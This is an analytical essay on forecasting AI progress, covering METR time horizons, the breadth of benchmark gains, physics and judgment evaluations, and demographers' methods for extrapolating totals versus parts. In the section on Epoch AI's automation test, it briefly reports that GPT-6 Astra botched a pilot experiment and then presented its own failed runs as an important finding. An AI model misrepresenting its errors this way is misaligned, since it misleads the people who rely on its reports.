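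METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and others that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

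Both articles compare the update with an original chart on which the horizon doubled every four months, but the original chart, from March 2025, showed seven months. Four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, so the comparison already includes the effect of one change of task suite. Whether 3.6 months is an acceleration or a slowdown also depends on the starting date, because the January suite gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024.

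A fall in doubling time from 131 days to 110 means 19% more doublings a year. The January revision produced 26% more with mostly the same models, so the new tasks could account for all of this change, but so could better models. To tell which, an analyst would need time horizons for several older models on the November tasks, including some from the start of the trend, because half of January's change came from lower estimates for GPT-4.

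## Whether the remaining gain is broad

The gain that remains after removing the effects of test mix, contamination and scoring is real improvement, but it isn't necessarily general. Developers collect training tasks mainly in fields that customers pay for. A model trained on ten thousand new accounting exercises will probably do better on accounting tests, even if no test item leaked and the model learned nothing useful for other work.

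Suppose an index averages scores in programming, mathematics, law and planning. One new model gains 10 points in each field. Another gains 20 points in programming and 20 in mathematics, but nothing in law or planning. The index rises by 10 points in both cases. A forecaster could reasonably expect the first model to have also improved in a fifth field, where no developer has collected training data, but would have little reason to expect this of the second.

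A gain is broad to the extent that it carries over to tasks unlike those the developer trained on. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a model, one with extra programming tasks and one without, and comparing them on unrelated work. If the extra training adds 1 logit in programming and 0.3 in contract negotiation, 30% of the gain has carried over. (This ratio is an adaptation, not a standard measure.)

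Outsiders can't run that experiment on closed models. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But nobody outside the company knows what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report rapid progress at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. By October, the best models won more than nine in ten runs at the basic difficulty level, though six months earlier the game had been hard for models to beat. This progress is good evidence of breadth if no developer trained on similar games; otherwise, it may only be one more narrow skill.

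### One factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, as expected if gains carry over widely. Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

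The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it works roughly like an average. For example, the weights are 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI used similar models' scores to fill in missing ones, which probably makes the benchmarks agree somewhat more than they would with complete data.

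The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape, and the remaining ones looked like noise. The second component gives high weights to tests in which a model does office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. Claude models had the five highest values and OpenAI models had the five lowest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The bottom five include both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component seems to reflect what each company works on more than how strong its models are.

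Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether models gain a broad ability or improve at each skill separately. Suppose a developer has one team for programming and another for translation, their methods have nothing in common, and each team adds one logit a year to its own skill. Across four models released a year apart, the two skills are perfectly correlated, and principal component analysis finds one factor that explains all the variance. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove this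 shared growth. Even then, a company with more money can collect more data in every field, which would again make separate skills correlated.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI considers the evidence weak. A more recent comparison points the same way. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 in software engineering. The three-point difference is small, about two and a half months of progress at the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year. Both models have improved a great deal in software engineering, as expected in a field both companies have targeted.

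The number of factors also depends on which tests the analyst includes. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, analysed more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, answered by 100 openly available models. It used an item response model that allows several abilities instead of one, with no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, each time it repeated the analysis. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, which helps explain why safety was a separate dimension here but not in Epoch AI's analysis.

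General reasoning had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.70 on MATH and 0.67 on MuSR. Squaring these correlations shows that general reasoning accounts for 94% of the variance in models' scores on MMLU-Pro, but only about half on MATH and 45% on MuSR. Even on reasoning tests, much of the difference between models can depend on something narrower than general reasoning.

BenchMIRT also shows that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to how broad a gain is. Researchers usually group BBQ, a test of social bias, with safety benchmarks, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Many of its questions require a model to keep track of who did what in a short story. A new model that improves on both MMLU-Pro and BBQ may therefore seem to have improved in two unrelated abilities when one ability raised both scores.

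All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could reveal different dimensions. Its method was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the model's average score on that benchmark. The dimensions therefore contain information about individual questions, but they can't show whether the gains came from one kind of training or many.

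### New problems with checkable answers

Problems with unpublished answers give more direct evidence of ability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems from experts in theoretical physics, covering 11 areas from fluid flow to quantum field theory. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with internet access and 46 without it, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

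Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One paper did a black-hole calculation in five dimensions, and the problem based on it required the four-dimensional version. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM-5.3 copied formulas valid only in five dimensions, while Astra adapted them correctly.

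Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak. But a leak would not easily explain Astra's results. On several problems Astra's answer differed from the expert's, and the expert then found an error in the original solution and arrived at Astra's answer. A model that had memorised the leaked solution would have repeated the error. Errors in physics tests seem to be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations and scores close to saturation when experts regraded leading benchmarks.

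Chandra and colleagues did not reject problems because AI could solve them, which avoids the selection effect that lowered first scores on the Leipzig questions. But they ran each agent only once, and with 50 problems the 95% interval around Astra's score extends from about 89% to almost 100%. They also did not test earlier models from the same companies, so their results measure a level of ability but not a gain.

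The problems all have new answers, but solving them mostly takes known methods. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research. The models' results differed little with and without internet access, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature. Solving these problems still shows a useful kind of transfer, since the models had to recognise which published method applied and adapt it, but it is weaker evidence about problems that need a new method.

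Models also vary in how well they handle changed conditions. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems based on published results in theoretical physics and 43 about what would follow if the theoretical conditions were different. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the modified problems without outside tools. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but an average over models would hide how much more the models differ on the modified problems.

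Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence, because there was no answer to leak. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's proof, published in September, shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Another concerns percolation, in which each link of an infinite grid is open with a fixed probability. The proof shows that no infinite connected cluster exists at the exact threshold for one to appear, in any grid of two or more dimensions. A computer can check the formal proofs of both results, so lenient grading can't explain them either. In some other cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

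These proofs show that the models can do more than recombine known answers, but we can't calculate a rate of progress from them because we don't know how many open problems the agents tried and failed to solve. Ten proofs in a year could come from 20 attempts or from 2,000. The list also grows only when an agent succeeds, so unlike a benchmark, it has no fixed set of problems that last year's models could have failed.

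In theoretical physics, agents' ability to calculate can far exceed their ability to do research. Chandra and colleagues note that agents have not yet made a notable autonomous breakthrough in the field, despite solving nearly every problem in the set. Calculation comes after someone has chosen a question and turned it into a problem with a definite answer. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents rarely switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when stuck, and the new problems they propose tend to dwell on uninteresting details. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions.

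### Work that depends on judgment

Automatic checking makes a model easier to train as well as to test. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply thousands of times a day. That signal is harder to get for a task like choosing a research question. If developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, we should expect smaller gains on work that takes an expert to judge.

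Epoch AI tested this on its own work, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, analysing data and planning a research project. Staff held the models to the same standards as an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

They did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on open-ended ones. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but still drew a cluttered chart, much worse than its human colleague's simple version.

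A model can meet 65% of the requirements and still complete almost none of the tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82% it would do so in 2% of attempts, at 95% in 36% and at 99% in 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can improve for a long time before an employer accepts any of its work, and then become useful quite suddenly. A lack of accepted work is therefore poor evidence against a broad gain.

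Hong and colleagues have already removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it lowers the average score, just as dropping saturated tests from an index does.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's November test of six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two have about the same score at the top of the ECI. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

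The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal index scores suggests that the index misses something important for this kind of work. Claudiness may be part of it, since simulated office work has the largest weight in that component, but Epoch AI estimated the component from much older models. The sample is also only 11 tasks. If the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around the average gap would be about ±13 points, so Fable's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

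METR has also begun testing judgment. Kinniment and colleagues' November update included tasks that matter for automating AI research but are hard to grade automatically. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess.

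According to the same article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These judgments are consistent if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use. The ratings would then indicate progress over the year, though not yet enough to produce useful designs. Neither judgment gives a rate of improvement that a forecaster could compare with the growth in time horizons.

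A fixed set of judgment tasks could eventually help show whether the gain extends to judgment. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tasks used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Giving each new model the same arguments would keep changes in the mix of tasks from affecting the scores. The answer key would still be human ratings, so METR would need to know how closely the raters agree before it could interpret a small gap between models and people.

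### Which fields share the gain

The evidence for a broad gain is strongest for tasks with clear outcomes. In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement in time horizons. A few leaked tests would not easily explain similar rates across such different tasks, but developers could have produced them by investing in all these fields, without progress in one field helping another.

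The gains in checkable work also help people outside the benchmarks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had the same task, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. But the task was to optimise something easily measured, much like the work on which developers train their models.

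METR has repeatedly found a gap between such work and open-ended research. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as finding security flaws or rewriting existing software. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. In the same month, Claude Mythos 5, which did so well on METR's hardest software tasks, chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks".

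There are some signs that performance on open-ended work, which is already lower, is also improving more slowly, which would make the gap matter more to a forecaster. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured in April comes from metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily verify answers, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Only one measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no clear acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

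Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 1.8 years of progress at METR's January rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. However, part of the gap comes from differences in measurement, because the ECI horizons are extrapolated from an index and the companies' tasks and grading differ from METR's.

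The remaining gain clearly extends to programming, mathematics, optimisation and calculation in physics. It extends in part to everyday professional work, where models with the same score on an overall index differ widely. The evidence of a lag is most consistent for choosing research questions, designing evaluations and judging arguments. Models have improved at designing evaluations, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have no measured rate of improvement to extrapolate for these tasks.

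## Extrapolating the parts and extrapolating the total

If AI improves more slowly at work that depends on judgment than at programming, the parts of an index that covers both rise at different rates. A forecaster can extrapolate the total, or extrapolate each part and add the results. The two forecasts generally disagree, even when both use the same data and neither contains a mistake.

### Why forecasts by cause are more pessimistic

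In 1995, the demographer John Wilmoth examined whether forecasting each cause of death separately makes mortality forecasts more pessimistic. According to *Modelling cause of death mortality and the impact of cause elimination*, he demonstrated that it does with some standard methods, which consistently forecast higher total mortality from the sum of the separate causes than from the combined data.

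Wilmoth (2005) explains in *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections* that the causes that decline most slowly make up a growing share of the remaining deaths, so the total declines more and more slowly. In the long run, its rate of decline approaches that of the slowest-declining cause.

To derive this, suppose that each part Fᵢ of a total declines at its own constant rate rᵢ:

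F(t) = Σ Fᵢ e^(−rᵢt)

At any moment, the total's rate of decline R is the average of the separate rates, weighted by each part's current share sᵢ of the total:

R = Σ sᵢrᵢ

Parts that decline fast lose share, which lowers the average. Differentiating gives the speed at which it falls:

dR/dt = −Σ sᵢ(rᵢ − R)²

The sum on the right is the variance of the rates. It is zero only if all parts decline at the same rate, and then the two forecasts agree. Otherwise the total's rate of decline falls over time, and extending its current rate gives a lower forecast than extrapolating the parts.

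The same arithmetic applies to an AI model's failures. In an invented example, a model fails 40% of the items in a benchmark. Items with checkable answers account for 30 of those percentage points, and failures on them fall at a rate of 1.0 a year, or about 63% annually. Items that require judgment account for the other 10 points, and failures on them fall at a rate of 0.1 a year, or about 10% annually. Total failures therefore initially fall at a rate of 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775 a year.

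| Years from now | Checkable failures | Judgment failures | Sum of the parts | Total extended at 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 9.0% | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

After three years, extending the total gives 3.9% failures (a score of 96.1%), while extending the parts gives 8.9% (a score of 91.1%). The scores differ by only five points, but if the parts keep their separate rates, failures would take more than nine years to fall to 3.9%, rather than three.

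Fitting the trend to past results makes the forecast from the total even more optimistic. With the same constant rates, the model would have failed 92.6% of the items a year ago, so the total fell at an average rate of 0.84 over the past year. Extending that rate gives 3.2% failures after three years. But the total's rate of decline had already slowed from 0.89 to 0.775 during that year, so a forecaster with precise enough data could detect some of the slowdown without splitting the total.

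The same selection makes a benchmark's unsolved items harder over time, but here the forecaster can see the groups and measure how fast each one shrinks.

### What each forecast takes for granted

Forecasting by parts has its own problems, and Wilmoth later advised against it. In 2003, he served on an expert panel that reviewed the official forecasts for the US Social Security system. The system's trustees projected mortality separately for five age groups, two sexes and seven causes of death, which required them to assume 70 long-run rates of decline.

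The panel found little evidence behind these numbers. The trustees' data on causes of death began only in 1979, yet their projections extended for 75 years and beyond. For cancer at ages 65 to 84, they assumed that death rates would fall by 0.5% a year, although over the previous two decades the rates had risen slightly for men and by about 1% a year for women. The panel recommended studying the causes of death but projecting total mortality at each age. It agreed that the decline in mortality would probably slow in the very long run, but wanted the trustees to state that assumption explicitly instead of leaving it implied by 70 others.

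AI forecasters have even less data on each part. Many benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, so a separate trend for each subject may be based on only a handful of models.

Wilmoth's other objection was that nobody had a sound model of how the causes affect one another. In AI development, the parts are linked because companies decide what to work on. Suppose that after one year, when judgment items cause almost half the failures in the example, companies start working on them, and these failures also begin to fall at a rate of 1.0. The model then fails 2.7% of the items after three years, which is lower than either forecast.

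A forecaster who extends the parts assumes that each will keep improving at its current rate. Extending the total at a constant rate requires the slow part to speed up, which people who extend a total rarely mention. For total failures to reach 3.9% in the example while checkable failures fall as before, judgment failures would have to drop to 2.4% within three years. That is an average rate of decline of 0.47 a year, nearly five times the current rate.

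Oeppen's *Coherent forecasting of multiple-decrement life tables* proposes keeping the two forecasts consistent by forecasting how deaths divide among ages and causes, rather than forecasting each cause's death rate separately. Because the shares must add up to one, the parts cannot contradict the total. For AI, a forecaster could similarly project the total failure rate together with each category's share of the failures. This would show how fast the slow part would have to improve for the total forecast to hold, though not which forecast is right.

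Extrapolating the parts is most useful when there is a specific reason to expect one of them to change. The parts can be inputs to AI development as well as groups of items. Ho and colleagues estimate that ability at the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed constant. That leaves roughly 0.25 units for growth in compute. If yearly growth in the logarithm of compute halved, the parts would add up to about 0.42 units a year, while extrapolating the total would still give 0.55.

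The split between algorithms and compute is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from only three families of open models. They estimate that algorithms contribute 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. If compute growth halved, the total would be 0.33 to 0.53 units a year, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size.

### A record that outlasted its first source

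Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, make the best-known argument for extrapolating the total. They recorded the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. It rose from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, at a nearly constant rate of 0.243 years (89 days) per calendar year. A straight line accounts for 99.2% of the variation.

Gains in life expectancy came mostly from lower death rates among the young before 1950 and from better survival past 65 afterwards. For Japanese women aged 65, remaining life expectancy grew from 13 years in 1950 to 22 around 2000. A forecaster in 1950 who extended the gains from childhood survival would have predicted a slowdown, since few childhood deaths remained to prevent.

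Some experts made forecasts of this kind. In 1928, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could possibly reach and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Non-Māori women in New Zealand had already passed that in 1921, but Dublin lacked the data. Oeppen and Vaupel looked at such limits that had been broken by 2002 and found that this happened an average of five years after publication. They concluded that the central forecast should follow the long-term trend.

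Their record has a close parallel in AI. Both series follow the best performer at each date, so a country or company that falls behind drops out, and a new leader can continue the trend with different methods. This makes a record steadier than the results of any single country or company.

Critics have questioned whether life expectancy ever rose in a straight line. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, published by the French demographic institute INED, finds that the pace varied with the source of the gains. Life expectancy rose more slowly while countries were reducing deaths from heart disease than it had earlier, when they were reducing deaths from infections. Further gains will depend on innovations whose form and timing are unknown.

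More recent data partly support both sides. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the world's longest-living populations has increased by only about six and a half years since 1990. If the data end in 2019, that is about 0.22 years per year, not far below the old pace. The argument for a slowdown therefore depends mainly on how the gains declined within that period.

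Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The average yearly gain for men fell from 101 days in the 1990s to 65 in the 2010s, and for women from 72 to 40. Gains slowed less in the leading regions, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that further progress is possible.

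In their figures for the highest life expectancy in any region, the men's record rose by 82 days a year over the whole period, almost exactly the historical pace Oeppen and Vaupel found for men. The women's record rose by only 49 days a year, little more than half the historical 89. Japan is outside this sample, so the women's world record may have risen faster. Still, a record can rise in a fairly straight line for a few decades yet rise much more slowly than the long-term trend.

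In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) followed people by year of birth instead of combining the death rates of a single year. In the leading countries, women born between 1900 and 1938 gained 0.46 years of life expectancy with each successive birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, which is 37% to 52% less.

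Andrade and colleagues then used Arriaga's method to find which ages caused the slowdown. In Switzerland, ages under 5 accounted for 54% of it, and ages under 20 for 70%. The later generations have already lived through those ages, so this part of the slowdown is observed, not forecast. Even when they doubled the forecast pace of mortality decline, the average gain was 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier generations.

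They also tested their methods on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy was already known. The Lee-Carter model, a standard method that extends a single time trend to which each age responds differently, underestimated their life expectancy by an average of 2.4 years. That error is 79% of the gap between the model's forecasts for the next 20 birth years and the old trend, so most of the slowdown it predicts could be error. The most accurate method was off by only 0.4 years, or 13% of the corresponding gap. Since that method also predicts slower gains, the slowdown is probably real, though perhaps smaller than some of the forecasts suggest.

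### New curves and the shape of the total

Whether AI progress will follow the life-expectancy record or slow down as in the failure-rate example depends on whether new sources of improvement replace exhausted ones. A simple model, which is not a published result, illustrates this. Suppose an index adds up scores on many skills, each worth up to 10 points. Each skill follows an S-curve, improving by one logit a year, and reaches its halfway point a year after the previous one. The index then rises by exactly 10 points every year, even though progress on each skill starts slowly, speeds up and levels off.

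Now suppose the sequence ends with the skill that contributes 1.2 points today and will reach its halfway point in two years. The table compares the index's yearly gains in that case with its gains if new skills keep arriving at the old pace and if they start arriving twice as often.

| Year | New skills at the old pace | No new skills | New skills twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
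| 2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| Total | 50.0 | 25.0 | 79.2 |

Past scores barely distinguish these futures. Over the previous three years, the index would have gained 9.9, 9.8 and 9.5 points in the case without new skills, and 10.1, 10.3 and 10.8 in the case where they arrive twice as often. With ordinary measurement error, all three histories would look like the same straight line. Fitting an S-curve to every skill visible today would produce the forecast in the "no new skills" column, while extending the total would produce a forecast of 10 points every year.

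In a real index, new curves can come from new tests or from new ways of improving models. A fixed benchmark cannot gain curves beyond the items it already contains, so its score has to level off. An index whose maintainers keep adding harder tests can continue to rise, but only if models improve on those tests.

Reasoning training was the other kind of new curve. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 at high effort scores 0.74 units above GPT-4o, more than a year's progress at the average rate, yet the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. The main source of gains moved from the first stage of training to the second, much as gains in life expectancy moved from childhood to old age. On tasks with checkable answers, recent AI progress therefore looks more like the life-expectancy record than the failure-rate example.

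That record lasted 160 years, however, while the comparable AI series cover only a few years and perhaps one major change of source, so they offer little evidence of how often such changes happen. The slow part may also matter more outside benchmarks. If an employer can use a piece of work only when both the calculations and the judgment are sound, failures of judgment will eventually limit how much work is usable, as in the failure-rate example, unless developers find a way to train models on judgment.

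### How forecasts have performed

Ho and colleagues tested their index by fitting a straight line to frontier models released before September 2024 and extending it for a year. They chose that date as an especially hard test because it fell just before the first reasoning models appeared. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

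A different starting date could have produced a larger error. By their own estimate, the growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024. Extending the earlier rate from that month would have predicted only about half of the next year's gain. A strict version of the test would also estimate the older models' abilities using only results available at the time, because later results can change those estimates.

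Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran a larger test on thousands of openly available models. For each of six benchmarks and each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated an upper limit on scores that 98% of models stay below after fine-tuning and other later training. They repeated the same check three times, fitting the limits to models from one period and testing them on models from the next, with data up to March 2025.

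On four of the benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of newer models below the old limit stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In advanced mathematics, too many new models exceeded the limit, and the limit kept rising. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also exceeded the old limit, but by less.

The two-point criterion is less demanding than it appears. Even a limit that is much too high can miss the target by at most two points, because the share of models below it can't exceed 100%. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues also used a measure that penalises limits for being too high, and it was also stable for the four benchmarks. They later evaluated about 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026. The old limits held for most of them, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

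The test compared old and new models only where their compute budgets overlapped. It therefore checked whether the relationship between compute and scores stays the same over time, but not whether the curve holds at larger budgets. Forecasting the scores of next year's largest models would require both to be true.

Here the split by benchmark was more informative than an average would have been. A combined limit for all six tests would have been somewhat too low and would not have shown why. The separate results show that the error was in mathematics, where a new source of improvement had appeared, and they give no reason to raise the forecasts for the other four tests.

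Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes how quickly Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon became outdated. In mid-January, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

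In February, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Her January median was probably too low. Even if the horizon doubled every 196 days, the slower average pace since 2019, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 38 hours by the end of the year, near the top of her original range. If it doubled every 131 days, the pace since 2023, it would reach about 68 hours. To pass 100 hours, it would have to double about every 107 days, faster than either trend.

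The choice of trend changed the forecast about as much as the new measurement did. From the earlier model's five hours in late November 2025, the slower pace gives about 21 hours by the end of 2026 and the faster one gives about 42.

Wherever these forecasts missed, they were too low, but they provide few independent tests because they cover overlapping years and reasoning models probably contributed to most of the errors. The results show that forecasts made just before a new training method spreads tend to be too low, but not how often that will happen again or whether a forecast made during a boom will be too high.

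### A procedure for extending a trend

The following steps adapt the demographers' experience to AI scores.

1. Fix the mix. Use the same items, weights and test conditions for every date, and remove the estimated effect of contamination. If that estimate is a range, calculate the trend at both ends of it.

2. Extend the total and the parts separately. Use the same starting period for both and a scale suited to the measure, such as the logarithm of the failure rate. A few broad parts are better than many narrow ones with little data. The method of measuring the trend also matters. Wilmoth compared a line fitted to all years with one drawn through only the first and last. For Americans over 65 between 1950 and 2000, the first method gave a yearly decline in death rates of 0.98% and the second 0.84%. His panel had no good reason to prefer either, so it used the average.

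3. Report the gap between the forecasts and what would have to happen for each to come true. In the failure-rate example, the gap is 3.9% against 8.9%, and the lower figure requires judgment failures to fall nearly five times as fast as they do now. Readers can then consider whether anything is likely to cause that.

4. Carry the uncertainty of each part into the result. Suppose the 95% intervals around the two rates in the example are 1.0 ± 0.2 and 0.1 ± 0.1, and the errors are independent. The sum of the parts after three years is then roughly 6.5% to 11.3%, while extending the total gives 2.5% to 6.2%. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of method matters more than the statistical error in either forecast. Judgment items cause only a quarter of today's failures but contribute about 86% of the variance in the sum, so better data on them would improve the forecast most. If the same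 event could speed up or slow down both parts, such as a change in computing budgets, the interval should be wider.

5. Test both methods on held-out years. Fit each to the results available at an earlier date, forecast the years that followed, and repeat this from several starting dates. The test should cover the same length of time as the real forecast, because the methods may differ little at first. In the example, they are only 1.7 percentage points apart after one year. With 1,000 items, the sampling error around a failure rate of 20% is about ±2.5 points, so a single held-out year would probably not settle which method is better. After two years the gap is 3.8 points and the error about ±2, which is enough to tell them apart if the benchmark has not saturated by then.
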